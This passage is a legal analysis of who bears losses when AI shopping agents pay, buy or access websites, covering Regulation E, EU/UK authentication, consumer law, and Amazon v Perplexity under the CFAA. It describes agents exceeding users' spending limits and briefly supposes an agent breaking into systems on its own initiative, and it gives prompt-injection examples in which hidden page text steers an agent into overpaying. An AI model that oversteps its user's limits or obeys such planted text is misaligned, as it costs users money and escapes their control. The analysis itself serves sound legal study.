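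The hardest case is a malicious page whose hidden text causes the agent to pay a fake shop $900 for a dishwasher. The user could argue that the fraudster initiated the payment by controlling the agent. The Regulation E commentary partly supports this argument because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the access device, such as a card, from the consumer through fraud. The bank could reply that the fraudster never had the card and that the user's own agent made the payment. The user would have a stronger claim if the agent had revealed the card number and the fraudster had used it. A credit card user can avoid this argument by disputing the charge on the ground that the dishwasher was never delivered.

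If a thief took over the account, the user should recover most or all of the money. The user gave the card to the agent's developer, not to the thief, so the exclusion for furnished access devices should not apply. The $50 limit applies to a credit card, and the tiers in the table apply to stolen debit card details. It is less clear whether a stolen login for the agent's app counts as an access device. If it does not, the user would owe nothing for a debit payment reported within 60 days of the statement. In practice, the theft may be hard to prove, because a thief's instruction to the agent may look just like the user's.

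All of these rights depend on the payment being made by card or bank transfer. FBT Gibbons points out that x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay instantly in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady value). It has no chargebacks, which card issuers use to reverse payments. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse transfers, but usually only at the request of a court or government body. In FBT Gibbons' view, Regulation E does not protect these payments either, so the user would bear the loss in all three cases unless the recipient or the developer repaid it.

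### Strong customer authentication in the EU and UK

EU and UK rules generally require strong customer authentication for online payments. The customer must confirm their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The rules presuppose that a human is available to do this.

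FBT Gibbons describes how a payment fails when an agent makes it by itself. The card industry's authentication system, 3-D Secure, can use up to 150 pieces of data to judge whether a payment looks genuine. An agent running in a data centre has no typing rhythm or screen activity, so the card issuer becomes suspicious and asks for a one-time code, which the agent cannot receive.

One solution is to keep the human involved. Chargeflow reports that users of OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched for some US subscribers on November 13, 2026, approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. In Europe, Visa announced on July 2, 2026 that agents had made live purchases from four merchants using passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a user's device. According to TinyFish, more than 30 card issuers took part, and the passkeys met the EU's authentication requirements.

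Authentication is weaker evidence of consent if the user confirms only a general instruction in advance. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the agreed way. Payment providers usually bear the loss from unauthorised payments unless the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A British user whose agent bought a $900 dishwasher would therefore argue that they had consented only to a $500 one, even though the authentication was valid.

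The UK Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on July 14, asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for AI agents. The government also plans to let the Financial Conduct Authority replace the detailed authentication rules with more flexible ones. The consultation closed on October 6, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

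### What a signed mandate would prove

Several payment protocols from 2025 and 2026 record a user's permission as a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy. The signature lets others check that someone signed the statement with the user's private key and that nobody has changed it since.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two of these records. The Intent Mandate records the user's conditions, such as a dishwasher for under $500, and the Cart Mandate records the actual purchase. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, announced on March 5, 2026, similarly links the user's identity and instructions to what the agent did. Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol instead limits the payment. According to FBT Gibbons, the protocol's payment token works only for a particular merchant and cart total, and the AI model never sees the card details. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol,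 launched in late 2025, uses separate signatures to identify an approved agent, the consumer and the payment details.

If the Intent Mandate has a $500 limit and the cart costs $900, the two records prove that the agent exceeded its instructions. A system that compared them should have blocked the payment. But this proof would not necessarily help a debit card user against the bank, because under Regulation E a consumer who gives someone their card is liable even if that person exceeds their authority. It would help a credit card user more, because a merchant that received the $500 limit could hardly claim that the agent appeared to have authority to spend $900. The records would also support a claim against the developer.

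A mandate can also count against the user. If the agent wrote in a limit of $1,500 and the user signed without reading it, the record would show permission for a $900 purchase the user did not want. A malicious page could steer the agent to a bad purchase within the user's limits, and a thief with the user's unlocked phone might be able to sign a new mandate. A signature cannot prove who was holding the phone or whether they understood what they signed, although FBT Gibbons describes the audit trail from Visa's protocol as "non-repudiable evidence".

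TinyFish notes that dispute files have no standard place for a mandate or for evidence of how the agent interpreted it. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute code for an agent's mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the developer's logs could help a company show that a user authorised its agent. On September 1, 2026, EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, published a draft framework for interpreting a consumer's authorised intent over time.

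### Card-network rules and regulators' statements

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. According to Chargeflow, the version in Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 requires agent providers to verify the cardholder's identity, obtain consent, put an expiry date on instructions and use only criteria that the cardholder has set. They must also keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days.

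The same rules, as quoted by TinyFish, make the cardholder responsible for the provider's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Regulation E would probably lead to the same result when an agent misreads an instruction and pays by debit card. But the rules cannot make users pay more for a thief's purchases than Regulation E allows, because a bank cannot raise those limits by contract. Goodwin adds that a provider's compliance with network rules does not prevent its users from suing it for exceeding their instructions.

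Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents as of April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard's separate principles for agent payments call for clear user intent, secure credentials and verifiable agents, but do not cover liability.

US officials have commented on the problem without making rules. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in September 2026 that the question was shifting to "proving that an agent has the authority to pay on the buyer's behalf". He also called for stronger safeguards against unintended purchases, according to *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026). In November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine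 points out that the AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, does not allocate these losses.

The New York attorney's proposal makes sense for clear errors, such as ignoring a $500 limit, because the developer can improve the software or add a check before payment. It is harder to apply when the user's instructions leave something unsaid. In Goodwin's example, an agent books an itinerary that meets all the user's stated conditions but leaves only an hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, while the developer could argue that the agent did exactly what the user asked.

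## How does consumer protection law apply to agents that sell and agents that buy?

Consumer protection law regulates how businesses treat people who buy for private purposes. It covers matters such as honest descriptions, full prices, refunds and website design, and regulators can enforce it even if no customer sues. A business that deals with customers through an AI agent has the same duties as one that uses human staff. The law is less settled when the customer uses an agent, because many of the rules assume the customer will read something.

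### The UK's guidance for businesses

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the UK. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 9, 2026), it advises businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A parts shop that rents a customer-service agent from a software company therefore cannot answer a complaint by blaming the supplier, although it may have a claim against the supplier under their contract.

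According to the CMA, a business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. A customer asking about opening hours probably doesn't care, but one asking whether a dishwasher is worth repairing might. The business also must not exaggerate what its AI can do. Some US states have separate statutes on disclosing bots.

The CMA expects businesses to test an agent before using it and to check regularly that its answers are accurate and lawful. It wants humans to help with this monitoring because AI models can make up information. In one of its examples, an agent that handles refund requests must respect customers' statutory rights, such as those for faulty goods, and any more generous terms in the shop's own contract. If the agent keeps ignoring an extended returns period, the business should change the agent's prompts or workflow quickly, especially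 when it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

The guidance is not law, and a business does not automatically commit an offence by skipping a test. But UK law prohibits misleading practices and practices that fall short of professional diligence, so a shop that never checked its refund agent would have a weak defence. The CMA does not offer careful testing as a defence, and says the business is ultimately responsible if its agent does something illegal. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that the CMA can impose these fines directly under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

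### *Moffatt v Air Canada*: a chatbot's wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a customer can recover money from a business whose chatbot gave a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares on the day their grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

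Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon but did not refund the difference in fares.

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that a chatbot, though interactive, is still part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information there. Rivers also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

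Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline was therefore liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares, $20 too little because of two addition errors. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

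The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, does not bind other courts, and Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal never decided whether they would have protected the airline. The airline also gave no information about the nature of the chatbot. A company that could prove thorough testing might defeat a negligence claim on similar facts, although it could still be liable under consumer protection statutes that do not require carelessness. But the tribunal's rejection of the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity is likely to last, because software without legal personality cannot be liable for anything.

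### Section 5 of the FTC Act

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, summarises the FTC's tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

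Neither test requires intent. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the FTC does not have to show that a particular consumer was deceived. This makes section 5 well suited to AI agents. If a shop's agent tells customers that they have no right to return a faulty part, the FTC can focus on how a reasonable customer would understand this. It does not have to prove that anyone at the shop knew what the agent was saying.

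Customers cannot sue under section 5 and must usually rely on state law. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5 alone, so it often alleges breaches of more specific rules as well.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which advertised "conversational AI" as a replacement for human customer service staff. Air AI also sold business coaching and licences to resell its services. The FTC alleged that the company made false promises about earnings and refunds, and that customers, many of them small business owners, lost as much as $250,000. The complaint alleged violations of the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the Business Opportunity Rule.

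The FTC filed a proposed settlement in March 2026 that would ban Air AI and its owners from marketing business opportunities. It includes a judgment of $18 million, but the operators would pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the full amount. Such a settlement has legal force only once a judge approves and signs it.

The Air AI complaint concerned claims people made to sell an AI agent. Other FTC cases on AI products have also focused on marketing. National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026) reports settlements totalling $930,000 over false claims about an AI advertising service, and the FTC has acted over claims about an AI "robot lawyer". The wording of section 5 is broad enough to cover an agent's own false statements to customers, but these cases did not test that application.

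### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The order's 90-day deadline passed in March 2026 without a statement, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* by Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to an FTC chair. Several websites nonetheless describe an FTC statement on AI agents from that month. The FTC published a proposed statement on July 1.

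In the proposal, the FTC (2026) argues that an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. It reasons that AI companies lead people to expect accurate and objective answers. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the theory also covers other undisclosed objectives, including changes a company makes to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI act. The theory generally does not cover errors caused by the technology's limitations. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its objectives prominently, but not by burying them in its terms of service.

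The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. So did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center disputes the premise that reducing bias makes AI less accurate (*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*).

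ICLE accepts that the FTC can act against false advertising of AI, but argues that the First Amendment protects companies' editorial choices about their models' outputs. It adds that major providers already warn users that outputs may be inaccurate, and that companies can generally comply with both state AI laws and the FTC Act. Moriarty adds that the FTC once rejected a similarly broad theory of implied promises because it would have had almost no limits. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC had not issued a final version by early December 2026.

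Moriarty also observes that the proposal's reasoning could apply to product recommendations. Users might reasonably expect an AI system to consider only their interests, not those of advertisers or paid partners. On this theory, a developer whose shopping agent secretly favours shops that pay commission would be deceiving its users. This is a more promising use of section 5 than policing ideology, because the FTC can establish whether a shop paid for a recommendation, and commercial speech has less First Amendment protection than political opinion.

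### Conflicts of interest in shopping agents

The CMA discusses the same danger in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published with its guidance. It warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and could steer users towards products that are more profitable for businesses but less suited to the users' needs. Personalisation could make this steering harder to notice and increase the use of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make.

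A company that provides a shopping agent is itself a business dealing with a consumer, so it has duties to its user. The CMA considers it likely to be unlawful for an AI agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. Under its guidance, for example, a price-comparison service that uses an AI agent to find deals should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers.

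The research paper also describes an agent that manages a household's shopping, subscriptions and finances. The CMA suggests that such an agent ask for confirmation before high-risk actions and keep strong audit logs. It also recommends clear accountability, including liability when an agent acts outside the customer's instructions, but does not say who should be liable. Under existing law, a provider that advertised an agent as always respecting spending limits could be liable for a misleading claim if the agent often exceeded them.

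The CMA says AI agents raise questions about whether current protections are adequate, but it regards existing UK law as a strong foundation and opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of AI. That position is easier to defend when an agent is dishonest than when a rule depends on a human reading a page.

### Disclosures and cooling-off periods

In the EU and UK, an online shop must give consumers clear information about the product, the total price and any right to cancel before they place an order. When an AI agent places the order, the shop can argue that it gave the customer this information and that the customer chose to receive it through software, much as a blind customer might use a screen reader. This argument fits the view that an AI agent is a tool. But a screen reader conveys the price to a human, while an agent may complete the purchase without reporting it, so the shop could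 satisfy the wording of the rule without informing anyone.

Shops must also confirm the contract in a lasting form, such as an email. The customer may not read this until after ordering, so its usefulness depends partly on whether they can still cancel. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, describes the EU's right of withdrawal as allowing customers to cancel a purchase within 14 days for any reason. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery.

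This right could resolve many disputes about agents' mistakes. A consumer in Spain whose agent bought a €900 dishwasher instead of a €500 one could return it unused without having to prove a mistake or an unauthorised payment, though they might have to pay for return delivery. The EU right has exceptions, including hotel bookings for specific dates, so it would not help someone whose agent booked a room in the wrong city. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

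A cooling-off period is useful only if the consumer learns of the purchase in time. If the shop fails to tell the consumer about the right to cancel, EU law extends the period by up to 12 months. If showing the notice to an AI agent does not count as telling the consumer, the shop might have to take back a dishwasher the agent bought a year earlier. Emailing the notice to the consumer would reduce this risk, though less so if the agent also manages the consumer's inbox.

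### The "average consumer" when software reads the page

EU and UK law judge many commercial practices by their likely effect on the "average consumer", a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A false or deceptive practice is generally misleading if it is likely to lead this person to make a purchase or other "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, ask whether these tests, designed around human behaviour, will still be appropriate if bots do the buying.

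A shop could put white text on a white background that instructs AI agents to choose the most expensive dishwasher. A human would see nothing unusual, so a court that considered only the effect on human readers would miss the trick. But EU law also lets a court consider the average member of a particular group that a practice targets, and the FTC's deception policy makes a similar allowance. The court could then ask how the text would affect the average person who shops through an AI agent. This approach is better because the text changes what that person buys and how much they pay.

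To enforce the sale, the shop has to attribute the order to the consumer under contract law. It would be inconsistent for the shop to then argue under consumer law that the agent, not the consumer, made the decision.

An agent can also be harder to mislead than a person. Few people would notice a delivery surcharge deep in a shop's terms, but an agent could find it in seconds. If courts replaced the average consumer with an average AI agent as the standard, the shop could argue that the surcharge was no longer hidden. People who shop without agents would lose protection, as would anyone whose agent read about the surcharge but did not mention it. Courts can avoid this by keeping a human as the standard and treating the agent as part of that person's circumstances.

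Some practices are unlawful regardless of their effect on the average consumer. For example, the EU and UK ban false claims that a product is available only for a very limited time when the aim is to rush consumers into a decision. A shop that uses a fake countdown for this purpose breaks the law even if AI agents ignore it.

Agents could also affect the extra protection the law gives to vulnerable consumers. Malloch and Rust imagine consumers using agents to stay anonymous. A seller that sees only an agent may be unable to tell that the user is a child or has a disability. The seller then has less information to exploit, but it can also more easily claim that it could not have foreseen harm to that user.

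### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on November 11, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law on misleading and aggressive selling. Before the proposal came out, the think tank CERRE called commerce by AI agents "the blind spot" in the political debate on EU consumer law. Christoph Busch had argued that the act must explicitly regulate purchasing agents, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025).

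Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act addresses AI agents acting on people's behalf. But Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it can protect consumers well in this area, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

One of its general rules, article 10, could help. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the article would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. A similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, whereas article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, including an ordinary parts shop. Hidden text aimed at AI agents may not deceive any human, but it arguably distorts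 consumers' economic behaviour if it makes their agents spend more. The Commission could also remove the doubt by adding such text to a list of banned designs, which it could update without going back to the legislature.

Article 13 would be harder to apply to purchases by agents. It would prohibit some harmful personalised pricing, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out, so an agent that protects its user's privacy could also prevent the rule from applying.

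The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force.

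## Can a website lawfully keep AI agents out?

A website owner in the United States can generally refuse to serve AI agents by blocking their traffic, banning them in its terms of service and closing the accounts of customers who use them. The owner's legal claims are less clear if an agent gets past the block with a customer's own password. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Amazon probably could not use the main US anti-hacking statute against the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops in customers' accounts. Owners in Amazon's position now depend mostly on contract law.

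### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) uses the same words to define a federal crime and a civil claim, so a court that reads them broadly to help one company sue another also widens the crime. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, an analysis by a law firm, a company that sues must show that the defendant:

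- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had
- obtained information by doing so
- obtained it from a "protected computer"
- caused at least $5,000 of loss in total within one year.

Almost any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer. Loss includes the cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion, so a company that assigns a few engineers can quickly reach $5,000. Disputes about AI agents therefore tend to concern the first two elements: who accessed the computer, and whose permission they needed.

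Website owners often invoke a similar California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), alongside the federal one. CDAFA defines access more broadly, to include giving a computer instructions or causing input to it.

### Three earlier cases on authorisation

Power Ventures ran a website that let people see several social networks in one place. It used logins its users had given it to send promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Power acted without authorisation once it had received the letter, because the users' consent was no longer enough. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key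 to a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which can keep that person out despite the friend's permission.

The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the judges focused on authorisation and assumed, with little discussion, that Power itself had accessed Facebook's servers, an assumption that became important ten years later.

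*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money. He had permission to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering an off-limits part of a computer, such as a restricted folder, and not by misusing information from a part they may enter. The Court compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down. It did not decide whether a written policy can make part of a computer off-limits or only a technical barrier can.

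In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. It held that hiQ was probably not acting without authorisation when it scraped public LinkedIn profiles, because anyone could view those pages. But the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the dispute ended in a consent judgment against hiQ that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

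These cases gave Amazon reason to expect to win. A customer's Amazon account is behind a login, unlike a public profile, and Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to stay out, as Facebook had told Power.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy products on Amazon for a logged-in user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon says it complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on September 12 and September 29.

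Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, demanding that it stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents openly and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in the store. A browser normally identifies itself to each website in a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity had declined to use one that would have let Amazon distinguish the Assistant from a human shopper and block it.

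Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and the CDAFA, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon argued a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful, and that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Perplexity's legal argument was that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

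Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on March 9, 2026. According to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*, the judge relied on *Power Ventures* in reasoning that customers who let the Assistant into their accounts had not necessarily given it Amazon's permission. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concluded that an agent might break the law even when a user has given it access to their account. The injunction never took effect because courts put it on hold during the appeal, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues explain in *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (2026).

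### The Ninth Circuit's decision

At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a news report on Stockopedia. On August 4 the court rejected the key analogy and vacated the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the court the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

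The court relied on the route that information takes when a user asks the Assistant to buy something:

1. The user's browser loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page on the user's computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshot and send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon.

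Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court defined access as "entering a computer system itself", and the only computer that entered Amazon's system was the user's.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, citing a dictionary and a definition from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code. They concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one accessing Amazon. The *Restatement* likewise treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

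But this argument does not clear Perplexity by itself, because the definition the court cited also covers companies, and a company can use a tool to break into a computer. The court still had to decide who was using the Assistant, and it decided in Perplexity's favour because of the route the data took. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The Assistant was more like the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant did more than that extension, but neither developer's servers communicated directly with the website.

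The court supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. The rule can also help a company facing only a civil suit, because the CFAA's civil claim and its crime share the same wording. The judges worried that Amazon's reading might "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for shopping with an AI-assisted browser. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the court's use of the rule and complains that courts applying the CFAA tend to forget it.

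The court's reasoning does not fully remove that worry, because if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could accuse the user of doing so without authorisation. The accusation would be weak against an ordinary customer, who has permission to enter the account and has at most broken a rule about how to use it. *Van Buren* and the remark about terms of use in *Power Ventures* weigh against liability. The accusation would be much stronger against a user who kept opening new accounts after Amazon had banned them personally.

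Amazon's claim under California's CDAFA failed for the same reason. The statute defines access more broadly, but the court held that it still focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. This holding is the least convincing part of the decision, because Perplexity's servers determine which button the browser presses, and one could easily describe that as causing input to Amazon's computers.

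An injunction also requires proof of harm that money could not repair. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but the court found this argument weak and abstract. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince the judges either. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

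### Agents that run on the developer's computers

The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the court assessed who was likely to win on the evidence so far. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not rule on other claims, such as tort claims. Cooley points out that the result might differ if a developer controlled its agent more closely or if the developer's servers communicated directly with the website.

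Many newer agents fit that last description. An OpenAI Dot's requests to a shop, for instance, start from its cloud computer and not from a machine in the user's home. Within the Ninth Circuit, the legal position under the CFAA is roughly as follows:

| How the agent reaches the website | Which computer contacts the website | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant in the user's browser follows instructions from the developer's servers | The user's | The user accesses the website and the developer does not, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity* |
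| An agent on a cloud computer logs in with the user's password | The developer's | Unsettled, with more risk for the developer if the owner has told it to stay out, as in *Power Ventures* |
| An agent reads public pages without logging in | Either | Probably no violation, as in *hiQ* |

A developer of a cloud agent could argue that the user rents the computer and is still the one using it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the decision alongside McCarthy, points to a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that stored television recordings for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button, even though Cablevision owned the equipment. The same approach would treat a Dot's user as the one who accesses the shop. It would also avoid making a federal crime depend on where a program runs, which neither the user nor the shop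 may notice. But the Ninth Circuit put so much weight on the route of the data that a lower court could easily reach the opposite result.

All this assumes the agent does what its user asked. An agent that breaks into a system on its own initiative raises a different problem, because the CFAA requires intent.

### Later filings

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the court's judges (en banc), according to FindLaw (2026). It argued that the decision had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which potentially destructive agents may enter (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court denied the request on September 10, so the August ruling stands.

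*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could prove that the court was misinformed about how Comet reaches the store, it might be able to revive the CFAA claim, because the August ruling applies only to the facts then before the judges.

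### What a platform can claim against a user

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves, according to the company's letter to Perplexity. eBay amended its user agreement in February 2026 to prohibit "buy-for-me" agents and other automated systems that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission.

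A customer who personally accepted such terms has little basis for denying that they apply. If the agent opened the account, a court would first have to decide whether the agent's click formed a contract. The platform's quickest remedy is to close the account, as Resy threatens to do. That can be a severe loss for a customer with years of purchases, digital books or a gift-card balance there.

A court awards damages for breach of contract to put the platform in the position it would have been in if the customer had kept the contract. Suppose the parts shop bans agents, but the landlord's agent buys 10 door seals there for $150. The shop has made a sale. It might argue that a human would have seen its advertisements and bought some sealant too, but it would need evidence that this landlord would have done so. It might also have spent money on detecting agents, but very little of that spending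 would be due to one customer.

Some platforms try to avoid the problem by fixing damages in advance. The social network X, for example, introduced terms in November 2024 that set damages at $15,000 per million posts for people who access more than a million in a day. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that works as a penalty instead of a reasonable estimate of loss. Terms like these also target large-scale data collection, so they would hardly affect someone buying door seals.

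### What a platform can claim against a developer

A developer can argue that a shop's terms bind only the shop and its customer. That argument is often vulnerable because a company that builds a shopping agent has to test it, and its staff may have accepted the shop's terms when they opened accounts to do so. LinkedIn enforced its user agreement directly against hiQ.

If the developer never agreed to the platform's terms, the platform can claim that the developer interfered with its contract with the customer. Under California law, the platform must show that the developer knew of the contract and intentionally acted to cause a breach, and that the breach caused loss. A cease-and-desist letter is good evidence of knowledge, and an update that defeats a barrier within a day, as Amazon alleges against Perplexity, is good evidence of intent. Loss is easier to prove against the developer than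 against a single customer, because the platform can add up the effect of all the developer's users and compare their spending with that of similar customers who shop by hand.

Trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's physical property, is less promising. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent thousands of unwelcome emails to the company's staff. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because the emails had neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. An agent that opens a few pages to buy a dishwasher doesn't impair Amazon's computers, though many agents checking prices every few seconds might.

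An injunction may be the hardest thing for a platform to obtain. The platform would need to show that damages are inadequate, which is easier when its loss is hard to measure. But a loss that is hard to measure can also look speculative, and the Ninth Circuit viewed Amazon's evidence of harm that way.

### *Ticketmaster v. RMG*

RMG Technologies supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets from Ticketmaster's website before the public could. In 2007 a federal court in California granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction, finding that it was likely to succeed on its contract and copyright claims. The court treated RMG as having agreed to the website's terms because RMG had used the site with notice of them.

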